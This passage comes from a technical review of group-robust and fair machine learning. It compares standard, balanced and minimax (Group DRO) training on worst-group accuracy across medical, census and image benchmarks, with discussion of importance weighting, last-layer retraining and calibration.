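| Vascular lesion | 1.4% | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
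| Dermatofibroma | 1.1% | 1.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The standard model recognised only 2.6% of dermatofibromas, compared with 75.7% after balanced training and 69.6% after minimax training. Accuracy on melanoma rose from 43.7% to 58.1% with balanced training and 67.5% with minimax training, while accuracy on moles fell from 93.7% to 73.5% and 64.1%, respectively. Weighting the minimax accuracies by the share of each diagnosis gives an overall accuracy of about 65%, slightly less than a model would get by labelling every lesion a mole.

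Rarity only partly determines how hard a diagnosis is. Vascular lesions are almost as rare as dermatofibromas, but the standard model did much better on vascular lesions, so balanced training gave them more weight than necessary. Minimax training moved some of that weight to melanoma and benign keratosis, which are more common but harder to recognise.

The worst diagnosis varies from split to split. The worst score in each split averages 1.38 for standard training, 0.64 for balanced training and 0.56 for minimax training. Balanced training again achieves about 90% of minimax training's improvement over standard training. It also has higher mean accuracy across the seven diagnoses, at 70.1% compared with 66.7% for minimax training.

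In the workshop paper, Martinez and colleagues had used a version of these data in which moles made up 81% of the images. Average accuracy was 83.6% for standard training, 84.8% for balanced training and 78.6% for their own method. The lowest accuracies for any diagnosis were 0%, 33.3% and 51.9%, respectively. These results are less reliable because they don't come from repeated splits. The percentages also imply that the test set contained only about six dermatofibromas, so the 33.3% for balanced training means two correct out of six. Balanced training's small lead over standard training in average accuracy may well be due to chance.

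### Income and credit with attribute-only groups

The other two datasets are common benchmarks in fairness research. Adult contains records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has records of 1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings. Martinez and colleagues mainly used logistic regression here, to match the earlier methods, and left the protected attributes out of the features. The worst-group accuracies were:

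| Data and groups | Standard | Balanced | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 80.5% ± 0.4 | 80.3% ± 0.7 | 81.0% ± 0.4 |
| Adult, by sex and ethnicity | 80.6% ± 0.5 | 80.5% ± 0.5 | 80.6% ± 0.5 |
| German Credit, by sex | 70.7% ± 7.3 | 70.9% ± 4.1 | 71.6% ± 2.8 |

In the Adult data, the standard model classifies 92.3% of women correctly, and its accuracy for men is almost 12 points lower. Minimax training barely narrows this gap, to 10.9 points. A minimax neural network did slightly better for men, at 81.3%, but there was no standard network to compare it with, so the effect of the training objective is unclear. With four groups, every method tested had a worst-group accuracy between 80.0% and 81.0%.

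Men's cross-entropy fell from 0.411 to 0.395 under minimax training, a larger change than the variation of 0.006 between splits. This fits Singh and colleagues' results for logistic regression, where the predicted probabilities also differed more than the decisions.

The differences on German Credit are well within the noise. Each test set has 200 people, about 60 of them women, so misclassifying one more woman lowers women's accuracy by 1.7 points.

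### Same data, different groups

The hospital and income results differ greatly, but the two experiments differ in more than their groups. The hospital experiment used a neural network on the words of clinical notes, while the income experiment mostly used logistic regression on census records. The outcomes also differ in how common and predictable they are. The four experiments therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of groups.

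Comparisons that keep the data fixed support the same conclusion. In the hospital notes, regrouping the same predictions changed the worst-group accuracy from 21% to 88%, and the skin-lesion model had no significant gaps by age or race but very large ones by diagnosis. However, both comparisons evaluate a standard model under two groupings, and neither includes minimax training on the attribute-only groups. Pfohl and colleagues did study such training on records from the same hospital and found that standard training did best for every attribute-only group.

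On the Adult dataset, Delaney and colleagues used *OxonFair* to test groups that combined sex and income. Minimax training gained about 18 points for the worst group, compared with half a point in Martinez and colleagues' experiment, which defined groups by sex alone. The task was the same in both experiments, but the models differed, since Delaney and colleagues used boosted trees.

### Race, income and a shift in education

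*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* reports an even larger gap on Adult, with 47,621 people in six groups that combine race (white, Black or other) with income. White people with low incomes make up 64% of the total, and Black people with high incomes about 1%. The researchers trained a small neural network in four ways and repeated the experiment ten times:

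| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of the six group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.2% ± 2.2 | 54.7% |
| Robust to shifts, without groups | 2.9% ± 0.7 | 51.7% |
| Group DRO | 56.1% ± 3.9 | 69.5% |
| Group DRO with harder examples (their method) | 61.3% ± 6.1 | 71.5% |

The paper's "average accuracy", in the last column, counts each group equally, whatever its size. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about everyone in the three low-income groups and no one in the three high-income groups, for a mean of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The standard model has results close to these. In the hospital experiment, minimax training raised the mean over groups but lowered the accuracy over all patients, so an increase in this mean doesn't show that ordinary accuracy was maintained.

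The training and test data also differed in a way unrelated to the six groups. The researchers selected the training data so that every level of education was equally common, but kept the natural distribution in the test data. This shift makes the 8.2% hard to interpret, since the standard model may have done badly partly because of the groups and partly because of the unusual training sample. The experiment cannot separate these two causes without a run on unshifted data.

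Other results on Adult suggest that 8% is far from typical. Standard training gave 59.6% in Delaney and colleagues' experiment and between 45% and 53% in the study of pretrained models described below, although the groups in those studies were slightly different. Short training may also have contributed to the low figure. The researchers' own algorithm ran for only 200 steps, and a standard network with the same limit might have learned little more than that most people in the dataset have low incomes.

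The shift also favours the new method over Group DRO, because the new method is designed to guard against differences between training and test data within each group. Even so, its five-point lead is about as large as the variation between trials. The lead grew when the researchers varied the share of better-educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was then about 40% to 45% for Group DRO and 60% to 63% for the new method. These results use the new method's best setting, an advantage Group DRO did not have, but the choice of setting made little difference in the main experiment.

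The large gap between standard training and Group DRO is harder to dismiss, because both used the same shifted data and the same network. The training objective therefore mattered a great deal for these groups, though the size of the effect may be specific to this experiment.

### Do large pretrained models remove the gap?

Most of the models so far are small by current standards, and more capable ones might serve every group well without special training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested this for tabular foundation models in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. These models are large networks trained on many other tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table with known labels, such a model can predict the labels of further rows without additional training.

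Kim and colleagues used five benchmarks: the Adult data, a bank's marketing calls, credit-card defaults in Taiwan, online shopping sessions and taxi rides in Mexico City. For each dataset, they chose three or four binary attributes and combined each one with the label, forming four groups per attribute. They averaged the worst-group accuracies over the attributes. Some of the attributes are protected, such as sex and race, but many are not, such as whether a taxi ride was on a weekday.

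| Model | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard | 45.3% | 42.0% | 28.5% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost, standard | 52.6% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 55.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3, a foundation model | 49.2% | 43.0% | 31.1% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| GEORGE, a neural network with Group DRO | 60.2% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 52.8% | 62.9% |
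| TabPFN-3 with Group DRO | 67.9% | 80.1% | 60.4% | 81.7% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

Pretraining helped very little. TabPFN-3's average worst-group accuracy was only two points higher than XGBoost's, and the newer TabPFN-3.5 reached 49.3%. Changing the objective had a much larger effect. GEORGE, an ordinary neural network with Group DRO, scored about 14 points higher than any foundation model without Group DRO, although it did worse on the taxi data.

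Neither GEORGE nor the adapted TabPFN was given the groups used in the evaluation. Both sorted the training examples into clusters of similar cases within each label class, then minimised the loss on the worst cluster. Every estimated group was therefore defined partly by the label, but not by the protected attribute. Some of the improvement may come from better performance on the rarer label, much as in the skin-lesion experiment.

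### How the adapted model works

TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote among the labelled examples. For a new case $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i(x) \propto \exp\!\big(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\big),$$

where $v_i$ stands for the label of example $i$, the vectors $k_i$ and $u$ represent that example and the new case, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small network $s$ decides how much each entry of $u$ counts, and so which examples get the most weight. Kim and colleagues trained only this small network, whose 8,320 parameters make up 0.016% of the model.

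They also varied which part of TabPFN they trained, from the small network up to the whole model. Worst-group accuracy was between 45% and 49% with the standard objective and between 67% and 73% with Group DRO, which did best when the fewest parameters were trained. Since the data and the pretrained model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the objective, more than the model's capacity, kept worst-group accuracy low.

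A simulation in the same study shows why a better model would not have helped. Half of all cases are positive, and a two-valued attribute $a$ agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. One feature reveals the attribute almost perfectly. Another, $x_2$, follows $N(0.5, 0.6^2)$ for positive cases and $N(-0.5, 0.6^2)$ for negative ones, where the second number is the variance. When the attribute points to a positive label, the classifier with the lowest average error predicts positive whenever

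$$x_2 > -\frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 0.5}\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx -0.79.$$

This rule is correct in about 98% of cases where the attribute and the label agree, but in only 31% of cases where they disagree. TabPFN also had a worst-group accuracy of about 31%, so it was close to the best classifier for the standard objective. The mean accuracy across the four groups was about 66% for TabPFN and 65% for the rule.

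With groups defined by the attribute alone, the rule classifies about 92% of the cases in each group correctly, which hides the problem. The minimax classifier for the four attribute-by-label groups ignores the attribute and uses a cut-off of $x_2 = 0$, which gives each group an accuracy of about 80%. Neither label is rare in this simulation. The gap comes from the association between the attribute and the label, so weighting the two labels equally would not remove it.

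The adapted TabPFN also weighted examples differently. For a typical case in which the attribute and the label disagreed, the original model gave 23% of its weight to examples from the same group, and the adapted model gave 56%.

### Where robust training helped less

The gains were smaller on more recent US census data. Kim and colleagues predicted income within Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, with groups that combined race or sex with income. Averaged over the three states, Group DRO raised TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1%. It rose by more than ten points in Arizona but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. The adapted model protects clusters it estimates itself, which may not match the groups in the evaluation. Where standard training already does fairly well for the worst group, protecting the wrong clusters can lower worst-group accuracy.

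## Why flexible neural networks hide the difference in training and show it in testing

When groups depend on the label, lowering one group's risk usually raises another's. A large neural network can escape this trade-off on its training data by memorising every example. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average and the maximum of the group risks are close to zero too:

$$r_g(h) = 0 \text{ for all } g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_g \mu_g\, r_g(h) = \max_g r_g(h) = 0.$$

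A network that fits the training data perfectly is optimal for standard, balanced and minimax training at once. But many networks fit the same data perfectly, and some do very badly on new cases from the rare groups.

This agrees with the theorem of Singh and colleagues, which concerns training risk. A network that can memorise which training patients died can also identify the non-white patients who died, so it can recover even attribute-by-label groups in the training data, unless two identical records have different labels. It has no memorised outcome for a new patient. Singh and colleagues expected this kind of overfitting to be milder in their own tabular data, which have far fewer features than images or text.

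### Group DRO on birds and faces

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated the problem on two image datasets that are still standard benchmarks. They built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The groups combine the label with the background in Waterbirds and with sex in CelebA:

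| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

The background is not a protected attribute, but it plays the same role in the mathematics.

Group DRO, their minimax algorithm, keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it takes an example from some group $g$, computes the loss $\ell$, and updates the weight and then the network's parameters $\theta$:

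$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell,$$

rescaling the weights to add up to 1 in between. The updates resemble those in Diana and colleagues' game, but the whole procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. If the network has memorised everything, $\ell$ is near zero and $e^{\eta_q \ell}$ is near 1, so the weights stop moving.

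Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with the usual settings until it fitted the training data. They then tried two forms of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data. The worst-group accuracies were:

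| Dataset and settings | Standard, training data | Group DRO, training data | Standard, test data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual | 99.9% | 100% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
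| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, standard training and Group DRO both fit the training data almost perfectly. Average test accuracy was also high, at about 95% on CelebA and 97% on Waterbirds, which hid the poor accuracy on the worst group. For the worst test group, the two methods did equally badly on CelebA, but Group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. The objective can therefore influence which of the perfectly fitting networks training produces, probably through the early steps, when the losses are still large.

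Once regularisation prevents the network from memorising the training data, there is again a trade-off between groups during training, and standard and minimax training resolve it differently. Under standard training, regularisation alone hurts the worst group, because the network misclassifies the rare examples it can no longer memorise.

Small groups still lose more between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty and Group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size to each risk and minimised

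$$\max_g \Big\{ r_g(h) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

With $C = 2$, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

They also compared Group DRO with balanced training, tuning the regularisation for each method. The third dataset in this comparison, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The groups combine this label with whether words such as "never" are present.

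| Dataset | Standard | Balanced | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balanced training achieved 86% to 88% of Group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy, much as it did on the hospital notes. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than standard training, because it put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others.

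Group DRO did not need exactly the right groups to improve on standard training. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, making 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

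### Why the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weighting examples makes little difference once a network fits them all. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. By then, networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

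A short calculation shows why. Let $y_i = \pm 1$ be the label, and write the score of example $i$ as $c\, s_i$, where $c$ is the overall scale of the scores. The margin $m_i = y_i s_i$ is positive when the example is on the correct side. If all margins are positive and $c$ is large, the weighted cross-entropy is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-c\, m_i} = \sum_i e^{-c\,\left(m_i - \frac{\ln w_i}{c}\right)}.$$

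A weight of $w_i$ has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $\ln(w_i)/c$. For a weight of 256, this reduction is 0.55 when $c = 10$ and 0.0055 when $c = 1{,}000$. Training keeps increasing the scale $c$, because a larger scale always lowers the loss once every example is on the correct side of the boundary. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary approaches the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

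The calculation also explains the effect of regularisation. An $\ell_2$ penalty keeps the scale from growing without limit, and early stopping ends training while the scale is still small. Byrd and Lipton found that the penalty restored some of the weights' influence, but that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and doesn't penalise a large scale, did not. They consider the penalty an awkward remedy because it makes the effect of a weight depend on a setting unrelated to how much each class should matter.

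In practice, training often ends before the weights stop mattering. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes over the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

Later work made the theory more precise. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes both training and performance on new data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) describes weighting at two extremes. It is optimal when the model is small relative to the data and ineffective when the model can separate the classes completely.

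Fitting the training data perfectly can lead to high test error in some groups when a misleading feature is easy to learn. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proves this for a simplified case in which at least 99.95% of the training data belong to groups where the misleading feature agrees with the label. In this case, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a smaller model trained with reweighted groups misclassifies less than a quarter.

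*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows the mechanism in a simulation with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and 1,200 noise features. The reliable feature alone could separate the classes almost perfectly, but the misleading feature has a larger scale, so the model learns it faster. The standard model uses the misleading feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions using the noise features, which doesn't help it classify new cases.

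Larger networks are not always worse for rare groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Le Pham et al., 2021) varied the size of several image and language models under standard training. Larger models were never worse for the worst group, and larger pretrained models were consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

A developer can also balance the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to reweighting when data is unlimited. The two methods differ when the network fits every training example, because reweighting keeps every example and so leaves the boundary with the largest margin unchanged, while discarding examples can move it.

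Idrissi and colleagues compared these approaches on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column shows the change in the four-dataset average when they allowed only weak regularisation and ruled out early stopping.

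| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average of four datasets | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% | −9.4 |
| Labels reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 76.2% | −6.5 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 78.4% | −12.0 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 78.8% | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 80.5% | −10.3 |

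Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only $4 \times 56 = 224$ of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, but it does about as well as Group DRO on that dataset. It is also the only method that hardly depends on regularisation. Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words in MultiNLI affect only a small part of the data, and that full balancing therefore does more harm than good.

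In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% to 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so Group DRO's advantage shrank from about 28 points to less than 2. Part of the gap between standard and minimax training on these benchmarks therefore depends on how carefully researchers tune the standard model. But this tuning uses the groups. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, the four-dataset average fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 14.9 for Group DRO.

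### Rare labels and misleading features

A group can do badly because its label is rare, or because its attribute points to the wrong label. Bayes' rule separates the two effects. For a two-valued label, the odds of a positive label given the attribute are

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid a)}{P(y=0 \mid a)} = \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} \times \frac{P(a \mid y=1)}{P(a \mid y=0)}.$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the base rate, and the second measures how strongly the attribute suggests the label. Applied to the smallest groups in three datasets, this gives:

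| Group | Odds against its label, given the attribute | Factor due to the rare label | Factor due to the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white patients under 55 who died | 14 to 1 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Blond men | 48 to 1 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 62 to 1 | 3.3 | 19 |

In the hospital data, most of the difficulty comes from the rarity of death, and a lower cut-off largely corrects for that. In Waterbirds, most of it comes from the background. An optimal classifier would call a bird on land a waterbird only if the bird's appearance were at least 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. That threshold is roughly the product of a factor of 3.3 from the label imbalance and a factor of 19 from the background, and reweighting the two labels would remove only the first.

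Clinical notes don't determine whether a patient will die, so even an ideal classifier would make some mistakes on them. In Waterbirds, an ideal classifier would make no mistakes in any group, because a clear photograph shows whether the bird is a waterbird. The trade-off in Waterbirds therefore comes from how the network learns from limited data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the background's influence by replacing it with plain grey in Waterbirds images. A network with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. They also trained a network on data with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and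 94% on grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird itself in their predictions.

### Correcting the network after training

If the network already has the information it needs, correcting its final step may be enough. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that the bias can be confined to the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label. The scores of rare groups were shifted in a consistent direction. They proposed either using a separate cut-off for each value of the attribute, chosen on validation data, or training a new last layer on balanced groups. Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the whole of training. After such a correction, larger networks could improve worst-group accuracy.

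Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its score for the bird and its score for the background, which helps explain why cut-offs work on Waterbirds. If all land backgrounds lower the score for "waterbird" by about the same amount, a lower cut-off for birds on land cancels the effect. Adjusting the cut-off corrects for both the rare label and the misleading background, but whoever uses the classifier has to know the attribute or estimate it from the image.

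Retraining the last layer avoids this requirement, because it can reduce the influence of the background features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, kept its features fixed and fitted a new last layer to a small, group-balanced part of the validation data. The last layer is just a logistic regression, so this takes little time. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

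| Dataset | Standard | New last layer | Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |

The new last layer nearly matches or beats Group DRO on the image datasets, but the comparison isn't quite even. On Waterbirds, the new layer was trained on validation images that Group DRO used only to choose its settings. The validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. On the other hand, last-layer retraining doesn't require a group label for every training example, as Group DRO does.

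Kirichenko and colleagues also found that held-out data worked much better for this step than the training data, which Menon and colleagues had reused. This is probably because the network has already memorised the rare training examples, so their features look easier to classify than those of new images.

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*, compared the features that various robust training methods produce and found them practically identical. They also found that the make-up of the data used for the correction mattered most. Together, these studies suggest that minimax training's benefit on such benchmarks comes more from how the network weighs its features than from learning different ones.

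A new last layer can't always recover the correct label. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, where only the bottom half determined the correct label. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 0%. A new last layer could still recover the label from the network's features when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. If the top digit didn't match the label in even 1% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the label for all three kinds of picture.

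### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods reach worst-group accuracies of about 91% on both image benchmarks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Their method adds a penalty to the worst-group loss for relying on differences between backgrounds, and a reward for relying on differences between labels. In their theoretical model, the worst group's error is

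$$\Phi\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}C\Big),$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the classifier uses the misleading feature and $C$ how strongly it uses the relevant one. With $C = 4$, the error is 2.3% if the classifier ignores the misleading feature ($S = 0$) and 31% if $S = 3$.

The figure for Waterbirds is slightly below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022, but small differences between papers mean little here. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' and 78.6% in the table by Park and colleagues, who took it from an earlier benchmark study. Some comparisons also mix results from different sources. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% for reweighted groups, which matches Idrissi and colleagues' figure, and 91.4% for Group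 DRO, which matches Sagawa and colleagues'. When Idrissi and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions, reweighting was half a point ahead.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data. It divides the training data according to how clearly the network separates each example from the other class. It saves several versions of the network during training, fits a new last layer to each, and then chooses the best. Choosing before fitting the new layers could discard a version that has good features but poor worst-group accuracy. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same group information.

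*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) addresses a different weakness of group DRO, which guards against changes in the groups' proportions but assumes that the training examples represent each group well. That assumption is doubtful for waterbirds on land, which have only 56 training images, and Jo and colleagues found that existing methods failed under a different split of the data into training and test sets. Their method also guards against shifts within each group. The allowance for these shifts is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

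### What wrong labels do to small groups

Mislabelled examples are a particular problem for attribute-by-label groups, because a wrong label also puts the example in the wrong group. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random, about 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would count as waterbirds on land and make up nearly 40% of that group. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the group would contain about 350 landbirds and 50 waterbirds.

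Standard training gives these images little weight, whereas a minimax method gives them a lot. If regularisation keeps the network from memorising their wrong labels, the group's loss stays high, so the algorithm keeps adding weight and pushes the network towards classifying landbirds on land as waterbirds. Without regularisation, the network can memorise the wrong labels, and the training loss no longer shows that anything is wrong.

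Researchers have mostly studied label errors using artificial ones. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) randomly changes 10% to 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, and *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* also assumes random errors. These experiments test how well a method works with noisy labels, but they don't measure how many of the original Waterbirds labels are wrong or how much those errors affect the published accuracies.

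## What the minimax classifier gives up

When groups depend on the label, minimax training usually lowers overall accuracy, as it did in the hospital data and the clinic. It also changes what the predicted probabilities mean and makes the result depend heavily on small groups and on accurate labels.

### Probabilities for a reweighted population

Martinez and colleagues prove their formula for $h^\mu$ by showing that the best prediction is the true probability of the label in an imaginary population where each group's share equals its weight. This population is the real one in standard training, but minimax training usually changes the groups' shares, so its predictions are not calibrated for real patients.

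Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and the developer gives the sick and the healthy equal total weight. Each sick patient then counts 5 times as much as in standard training ($0.5/0.1$), and each healthy patient 0.56 times as much ($0.5/0.9$). If 100 patients have identical records and 10 of them are sick, the sick have a total weight of $10 \times 5 = 50$ and the healthy $90 \times 0.56 \approx 50$. The model therefore estimates each patient's chance of being sick at 50%, although the true figure is 10%.

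In general, if the true probability is $\eta$ and the base rate is $\pi$, the model's output $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}, \qquad w = \frac{\mu_1/\pi}{\mu_0/(1-\pi)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the weights of the sick and the healthy. Here $w = 9$, which gives:

| True probability | Output with equal class weights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
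| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

This distortion is easy to undo, because $w$ is the same for everybody:

$$\eta = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

If the groups combine the label with a visible attribute, each attribute group has its own $w$, and the correction still works. If the attribute is hidden, $w$ varies from patient to patient, and the output alone no longer determines the true probability. In the earlier clinic with two tests, when all four groups have equal weight, a patient with readings of 1.5 and 0 and a patient with readings of 0 and 1.46 both get an output of 60%. Given those readings, the true probability is 35% for the first patient and 17% for the second.

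A developer can still recalibrate such a model by checking, on unweighted data, how often patients with an output of about 60% turn out to be sick. The resulting forecast would be calibrated, but it would be the same for these two patients. Developers can avoid this loss by also keeping the standard model, using it for the probability that a doctor reads and the minimax model for the decision. If the attribute is visible, a single model with the separate cut-offs described earlier can provide both.

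### Equal error rates and unequal meanings

A well-known conflict between fairness criteria also affects minimax classifiers. The share of positive predictions that are correct in attribute group $a$ is

$$\mathrm{PPV}_a = \frac{\pi_a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}_a)}{\pi_a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}_a) + (1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a}.$$

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, this share must differ between them unless the classifier raises no false alarms or finds no true positives. Alexandra Chouldechova drew this conclusion about scores that predict reoffending. The result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan mentioned earlier is closely related. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) describes most impossibility results in this field as conflicts of this kind, which arise when base rates differ.

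The conflict appears in the version of the clinic where the test works equally well in A and B. The minimax classifier then uses a cut-off of 1.00 in both groups and satisfies equalised odds, but its positive predictions are correct 69% of the time in A and only 37% of the time in B. For a patient with a reading of exactly 1.00, the classifier outputs 50% in either group, but the true chance of disease is 30% in A and 10% in B.

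Calibration and equal error rates conflict only when two groups have different base rates. Reweighting by label can spoil calibration even with only one attribute group, as in the example with a 10% base rate. Minimax training can therefore lose calibration without equalizing error rates.

### What the published calibration figures measure

Martinez and colleagues describe their minimax models as well calibrated and report an expected calibration error for every group. To calculate it, they sort predictions by the model's confidence in its chosen label, compare average confidence with accuracy at each level, and average the gaps. In the hospital data, this error fell from 0.576 to 0.073 for non-white patients over 55 who died, and from 0.087 to 0.021 for white patients over 55 who survived.

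Low calibration errors in these groups mean that the model's confidence matches its accuracy separately for the patients who died and for the survivors. They do not show that the forecasts are calibrated for patients in general, because everybody in each group has the same outcome. In the earlier example, a calibrated forecast gave 100 patients a 20% chance of dying, so it predicted survival with 80% confidence. That prediction was right for all 80 survivors, which gives a calibration error of 0.2 in their group, and wrong for all 20 patients who died, which gives an error of 0.8.

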